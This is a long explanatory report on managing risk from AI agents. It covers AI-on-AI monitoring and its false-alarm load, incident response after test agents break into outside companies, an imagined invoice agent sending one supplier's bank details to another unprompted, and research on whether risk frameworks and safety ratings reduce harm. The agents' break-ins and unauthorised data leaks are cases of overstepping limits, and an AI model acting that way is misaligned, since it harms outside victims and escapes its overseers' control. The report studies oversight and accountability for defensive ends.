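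Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers relied almost entirely on AI to monitor AI because there was too much data for people to read. If test agents take a million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff would need about 83 hours a day to check the 1,000 false alarms at five minutes each. According to Johnson, the guidance cautions against relying on AI monitors alone. A developer could use fixed rules to catch clear violations, such as an outside connection, and AI to choose which ambiguous cases a person should see.

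Automatic shutdown would have limited the damage once a break-in began. An agent that acts every six seconds takes 200 actions in the 20 minutes a person might need to read an alert and respond, but only two if software cuts its connection within 12 seconds. But stopping an agent does not remove a malicious package from a public repository. The repository's operators have to do that, and anyone who has already downloaded the package has to be warned separately.

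Before resuming, a developer should check its other tests for the same error, since a misconfiguration in one environment may exist in every copy. According to Johnson, the guidance also calls for executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project once they know the risks. Executives can accept a delay, although those with a release date to meet also have a reason to refuse it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further for training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Its guidelines also cover the investigation of misalignment incidents.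 The UK's AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also says that risks now arise earlier, during development, but it favours shared practice over mandatory requirements.

Public disclosure lets other developers check their own tests for similar errors. Anthropic's disclosures came over six weeks, during which another company with a similar configuration error could have found its own. A company that has been broken into needs to be told much sooner, because it may have to fix the vulnerability and change its passwords that day.

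### Who has to do what

In the summer cases, the company that built the model was usually responsible for testing it. After deployment, several parties share the work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced IR 8621, a report on the May event, which drew on more than 400 participants. Its areas for future work include clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, collecting evidence, and sharing incident information. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, only about a year and a half after its last revision.

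Suppose the invoice agent sends one supplier's bank details to another supplier without being told to. Each party has some of the information and some of the means needed to respond.

| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Whether other customers' agents have done something similar | Retrain, restrict or withdraw the model |
| The company that deployed the agent | The email, the tool requests and the permissions | Revoke access and contact both suppliers |
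| The employee using the agent | The task they gave it and any odd behaviour | Stop the run and raise the alarm |
| The supplier whose details leaked | Suspicious activity on its own account | Warn its bank, if somebody tells it about the leak |

The company is the obvious party to contact the supplier, because the two have a contract. If the fault lies in the model, the developer should tell its other customers. But the developer may not learn of the leak unless the company reports it, and the company may not know whether the model or its own instructions caused it. The company and the developer could agree in their contract to exchange records of any suspected control incident within a day, before deciding who was at fault.

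In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, observes that organisations often have well-tested plans for ransomware and data theft, but that few have updated them for AI incidents. Hengesbaugh recommends a framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, as a resource. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) has also published a conceptual framework, which aims to limit the damage and keep the business running.

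### People outside the organisation

People outside the organisation who are harmed by an agent have the least information and the fewest options. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October practices leave them dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly unfair, since organisations following the guidance would set up a channel for outside reports, and coordination with affected parties is one of its ten practices. But the guidance is voluntary and written for the organisation whose agent caused the harm. It gives victims no right to be told about an incident and sets no deadline for answering them.

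A reporting channel also helps only victims who know whom to contact. A company attacked by an agent may not know, and may spend days looking for a human attacker. The developer could save the company much of that work by disclosing when the agent had access, which systems it entered, what it copied or changed, and whether it left anything behind.

Companies can prepare for such a call with a readiness questionnaire from SANS, a security training organisation. SANS asks whether a company's plan for a breach caused by a vendor's internal test specifies whom to call, what evidence to request and what the company would owe its own customers. It also asks whether the company could switch to computing capacity it controls if its AI provider refused to process evidence during an incident, since a model's safeguards against hacking may block a defender's request to analyse an attacker's code.

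Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA issued guidance for defenders in early December. Faster containment helps a victim no matter who controls the agent, but it doesn't establish where the agent came from or who should pay for the repairs.

Better records would help future victims. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University told the May workshop that documentation of AI incidents relies too much on second-hand accounts and includes too little about the systems involved. Turri recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports. These proposals are in tension because a developer may disclose more in confidence, but an affected company needs to know which developer's agent was responsible.

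US law puts the duty to report an incident on the victim. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, passed in 2022, will require operators of services such as power and water to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours once the detailed rules take effect. Poireault (2026), in *US*, reported in September that the rules were expected to move forward soon but that key details were still uncertain. The October practices recommend that developers notify the government but do not require it. If a test agent broke into a power company, the company could therefore have to report the intrusion within 72 hours while only the developer knew its source.

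## Do these frameworks reduce harm or mainly document diligence?

An organisation can have a risk register, a certificate and an incident plan and still suffer the losses these are meant to prevent. For about twenty years, researchers have studied whether ERM works, mostly by looking at companies' market value. They know much less about whether risk frameworks work for AI, and very little about whether they work for agents.

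### ERM and the value of insurers

The best-known study, *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (Hoyt and Liebenberg, 2011), compared the value of US insurers that used ERM with that of insurers that did not. Because insurers did not have to disclose whether they used ERM, the researchers searched financial reports and news for phrases such as "chief risk officer" and "holistic risk management", then read each result to check that it described the insurer's own programme. They measured value with Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's assets divided by the cost of replacing them. Insurers with ERM were worth roughly 20% more.

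The insurers chose whether to adopt ERM, which makes this result hard to interpret. Merriman, in a synopsis of *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management*, notes that the users were larger than the other insurers, with less debt and steadier returns. Such companies might have differed in value even without ERM. Hoyt and Liebenberg tried to correct for this by estimating two equations together, one for the decision to adopt ERM and one for its effect on value. Before this adjustment, the users were worth only about 4% more. Most of the 20% therefore comes from the model's estimate of what they would have been worth without ERM, and depends on how well the model represents the decision to adopt it.

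The estimate also looks too large. An insurer might have assets that would cost $10 billion to replace and owe $8 billion, mostly to policyholders. At the study's median Q of 1.036, the company is worth $10.36 billion, of which $2.36 billion belongs to shareholders. A 20% increase in Q would add about $2.07 billion and nearly double the value of the shares, which is more than most managers would expect from a risk programme.

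In Hoyt and Liebenberg's 2008 version of the study, 15 of the 24 insurers with ERM counted as users because they had a chief risk officer, which may mean little more than a new job title. The 2008 version also shows how ERM could raise a company's value without preventing any losses, by improving its credit rating and so making borrowing cheaper. Rating agencies had begun to assess insurers' ERM, and Standard & Poor's gave a "robust" ERM framework as one reason for upgrading Munich Re in 2006.

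Other researchers have reached different results, even for the same country and industry. Lin, Wen and Yu (2010) found that US property and casualty insurers with ERM had an 11% lower Tobin's Q. *The effect of Enterprise Risk Management on the risk and the performance* examined listed Spanish companies outside finance from 2012 to 2015 and found that ERM neither changed their performance nor made bankruptcy less likely. By contrast, Gao, Hsu and Liu (2025), in *Enterprise Risk Management, Financial Reporting and Firm Operations*, found that among 648 companies, those with ERM produced better financial reports and later had steadier cash flows and share returns. Gatzert and Martin (2015) reviewed earlier studies in *Determinants and Value of Enterprise Risk Management* and warned that many covered a single region or industry, which limits how far their results apply elsewhere.

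Gao and colleagues' result is probably the best evidence in favour of ERM, because steadier cash flow is closer than market value to what ERM is supposed to achieve. But all these studies measure benefits to the company and its investors, and a company can have steady profits while its products harm people who have no claim on it.

### The risk management of nothing

In *The risk management of nothing*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (2009) argued that ERM had contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, which he blamed partly on an "impoverished" idea of risk appetite. In his view, a company's risk appetite comes out of a continuing internal process and depends on values as much as on numbers. For example, a bank that has only written down a maximum loss has not decided who can restrain a profitable trading desk as it nears that limit.

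Power also argued that ERM followed the "logic of the audit trail", giving each organisation an orderly record of its own risks without making managers confront how organisations depended on one another. Suppose ten banks hold similar mortgage securities, and each lists "sell the securities" as its response to a fall in the housing market. An auditor would find a complete entry at every bank, but if all ten tried to sell in the same week, the price would collapse and the response would fail for all of them. Power concluded that the security ERM provides is at best limited to certain conditions and at worst illusory.

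The same criticism applies to companies whose agents run on the same model, because no company's own risk register would show that they could all fail together. Power saw a possible alternative in business continuity management, which prepares an organisation to keep working through a disruption. For a company with agents, the disruption could be a week without the model.

ERM's defenders usually reply that the failures came from poor practice, and some risk professionals argued that the crisis happened because companies had not properly adopted ERM. The IIA's *Enhanced enterprise risk management and strategic decision making* cites a 2024 article on common problems in ERM programmes, including static processes, too much emphasis on reporting and too little influence on decisions. These are close to Power's complaints, but the article treats them as problems of implementation. *The Valuation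 Implications of Enterprise Risk Management Maturity* supports the defenders by finding that companies with mature programmes were worth about 25% more, and that top executives' involvement mattered most. Its data came through LogicManager, which sells risk-management software.

This defence cannot be tested if people judge a company's ERM immature only after the company fails. McShane, Nair and Rustambekov avoided that problem in *Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?* by using Standard & Poor's ratings of insurers' risk management. Insurers were worth more as they became better at managing separate kinds of risk, but going on to full ERM brought no further gain. The result casts doubt on the benefit of managing all of a company's risks together, which is supposed to distinguish ERM. Better implementation also does not answer Power's point about shared risks, because even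 an excellent programme covers only one organisation.

### The missing comparison for agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the harm caused by agents in organisations with and without a particular framework or certificate. The closest is *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), which used software to search public reports of 480 AI incidents for evidence that organisations had met nine requirements from the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and the EU's data protection law.

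Organisations detected only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, regulators and others found the remaining 456. Mumtaz and colleagues judged that the organisation had at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring requirement in 87.5% of the incidents detected internally, compared with 5.3% of the rest. They acknowledge that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that many problems found and fixed internally never become public.

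The comparison is also partly circular. Mumtaz and colleagues used how an incident came to light as one sign of whether the organisation monitored its system, so incidents detected internally were likely to score well. The study also includes only incidents, so it cannot show how many a framework prevented.

A proper comparison would need a very large sample. Suppose 1% of companies with agents suffer a serious loss each year, and a framework halves that rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 companies with the framework and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year, by the usual statistical standard. Like Hoyt and Liebenberg, they would also have to account for selection, since careful companies may be more likely to adopt a framework and less likely to have accidents anyway. The companies would also have to count losses in the same way. *A five-layer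 framework for AI governance* (2025) points out that there is no standard method of reporting AI incidents, and existing databases are voluntary and use different definitions.

### What developers disclose about their agents

Without data on outcomes, outsiders mostly have to judge companies by what they publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025, including chat assistants, agents that operate a web browser and platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, from its price to its safety tests, and gave developers four weeks to correct the results. Developers made substantive comments on only four agents.

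| What the developer had made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard, such as a data-security certificate | 25 |
| A general AI safety or trust framework | 15 |
| Results on tests of the agent's capabilities | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself, and not just its model | 4 |

Compliance standards were thus five times as common as published safety results. Most of those standards cover data security or management systems and do not test how an agent behaves. For example, the business software company HubSpot listed several compliance standards for its agents and said an outside firm had tried to break into the agents, but did not publish the methods or results. Staufer and colleagues see a weak form of "safety-washing" in this general pattern, in which companies publish high-level principles but only some of the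 evidence needed to assess the risk.

The index measures disclosure, so it cannot show that the other 25 agents were untested. A developer may keep results private to avoid helping attackers, or share them with customers under a confidentiality agreement. Safety information was scarcest for the business platforms, where customers are most likely to be able to ask for it. But people outside those contracts, such as a supplier whose bank details an agent handles, have only the public record. Developers may also be disclosing less about the underlying models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), leading developers' average score on a separate transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

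### Outside ratings of developers

Two nonprofit organisations rate how developers manage risk. SaferAI rates only the developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Developers lost points for vague promises, such as that they "may consider" a pause. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

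Stelling and colleagues caution that they rated companies' promises, not their actions. The developer xAI, for example, had promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. They also note that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. They say that closing the gap between typical and leading frameworks could improve safety substantially if better frameworks are associated with lower risk, but nobody has yet shown this association.

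The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and three companies failed. The institute concluded that the published frameworks have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. The institute also cannot verify what companies report about themselves.

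The index grades safety frameworks and current harms separately, so readers can roughly compare companies with and without a published framework.

| Company | Published framework? | Grade for safety framework | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | No | D- | C- |
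| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

The three companies with the best frameworks also have the best grades for current harms. But Meta and xAI have published frameworks and did worse on current harms than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have not. This is a weak test of whether frameworks reduce harm. There are only nine companies, the more popular ones have more opportunities to cause harm, and the frameworks mostly concern catastrophes, whereas the grade for current harms covers things like privacy, safety benchmarks and known incidents. Still, a buyer should not treat a published framework as evidence that a company's products do little harm.

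### Why organisations adopt familiar frameworks

Companies have good reason to adopt a framework their staff and auditors already know, even before anyone has proved that it works. A company whose accountants use COSO's framework can add an agent to the same records and have the same people test it, whereas a new method would require new training and perhaps new software.

A recognised framework also helps a company after something goes wrong. If an agent leaks a supplier's bank details, a court or regulator may ask whether the company took reasonable care. The company can show that it did more easily if it followed a published standard than if it designed its own controls, even if those controls were better.

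Customers also give suppliers a reason to get certified. Large buyers send suppliers security questionnaires, often with hundreds of questions, and a supplier can answer many of them at once with a certificate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show how often the supplier's agent pays the wrong invoice, but the buyer may not ask for that information.

Sociologists call this kind of behaviour symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the visible structures that others expect without changing much of its everyday work. *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* (Power, Scheytt and colleagues, 2009) argued that risk management had grown from a technical activity into a mark of good governance. An organisation might therefore adopt it partly to look responsible. *Organized Uncertainty*, Magne's (2011) review of an earlier book by Power, reports Power's view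 that talk of risk spread less because risks had grown than because neoliberal ideas had become more popular. This can only partly explain the talk of risk around agents, because agents have already broken into real companies' systems.

Symbolic compliance can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose the imaginary company requires the head of accounts payable to approve every payment its invoice agent proposes. With 300 requests a day, the manager starts approving them in batches. The record contains a named person, a time and a decision for each payment, so an auditor who checks only the record will find no fault with the control. The manager may also believe it works, because serious errors are rare.

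Mikes, who studied risk managers at work, found that they sometimes try to extend their authority and responsibility and sometimes try to limit them. A risk team might insist on approving each new agent but treat the model's behaviour as the developer's responsibility. If the developer treats the agent's use as the customer's responsibility, both can have complete records of their own part while nobody tests the whole system.

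A symbolic measure can end up reducing harm. A company might appoint a head of AI risk to satisfy its customers, and that person might then stop a dangerous project if they have the information and authority to do so.

### Who writes the frameworks

The organisations that write frameworks for agents often benefit when others adopt them. The table lists some likely benefits, but these do not establish why any organisation wrote its framework.

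| Framework | Writer | What the writer gains from its use |
|---|---|---|
| COSO's guide to generative AI | A body sponsored by associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives | Members can apply their existing skills to agents |
| TRiSM | Gartner | More demand for its research and advice on AI controls |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Income from certificates and from insurance tied to them |
| Guidance on agents from IMDA and GovTech | Singapore's government | Wider use of AI at home and influence on standards abroad |
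| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST | Progress towards its stated aims of adoption and US leadership |
| Safety frameworks | AI developers | A way to reassure customers and regulators while largely setting their own thresholds |

Writers with a stake in a framework can still give good advice. Auditors have seen many controls fail, and developers know things about their models that nobody else does. Their stake is more likely to affect what they leave out. An accounting body has little reason to conclude that agents need a discipline run by people outside accounting, and a company that sells certificates is unlikely to fund a study that might find them useless. Claims tested by someone without a stake therefore deserve more weight, but there are few of those so far.

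### The case for documentation

Even if a framework prevented no incidents by itself, its records could still be useful. First, they show who was responsible for a decision. Suppose someone raises the invoice agent's payment limit from $5,000 to $50,000, and a week later the agent sends $40,000 to a fraudster. If the company requires a signed record of each change, investigators can see who approved the new limit and what tests that person had seen. Without the record, several people may honestly believe somebody else made the decision.

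Records also make investigation possible. Mumtaz and colleagues judged that EU data protection law applied to 219 of the incidents in their study. In 92% of those cases, they could not tell from the public reports whether the organisation had complied. This lack of evidence protects careless organisations and leaves careful ones unable to show the public that they acted properly.

Outsiders can check whether a company has kept a promise it published. Stelling and colleagues could criticise xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a model card because the company had promised to share its results. The Future of Life Institute could likewise report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, because the companies had put those commitments in writing.

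Regulators can then make companies' promises binding. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate that framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer and vaguer ones. For example, a developer that promises outside audits "where appropriate", rather than before every release, runs little risk of a fine for skipping one.

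A regulator can reduce that incentive by setting minimum contents for every framework, and could start with commitments some developers already make. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing commitment on each of their criteria would score 51%, almost three times the median. On governance, which includes audit and board oversight, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. The regulator would still have to check that the audits took place and that managers acted on the results.
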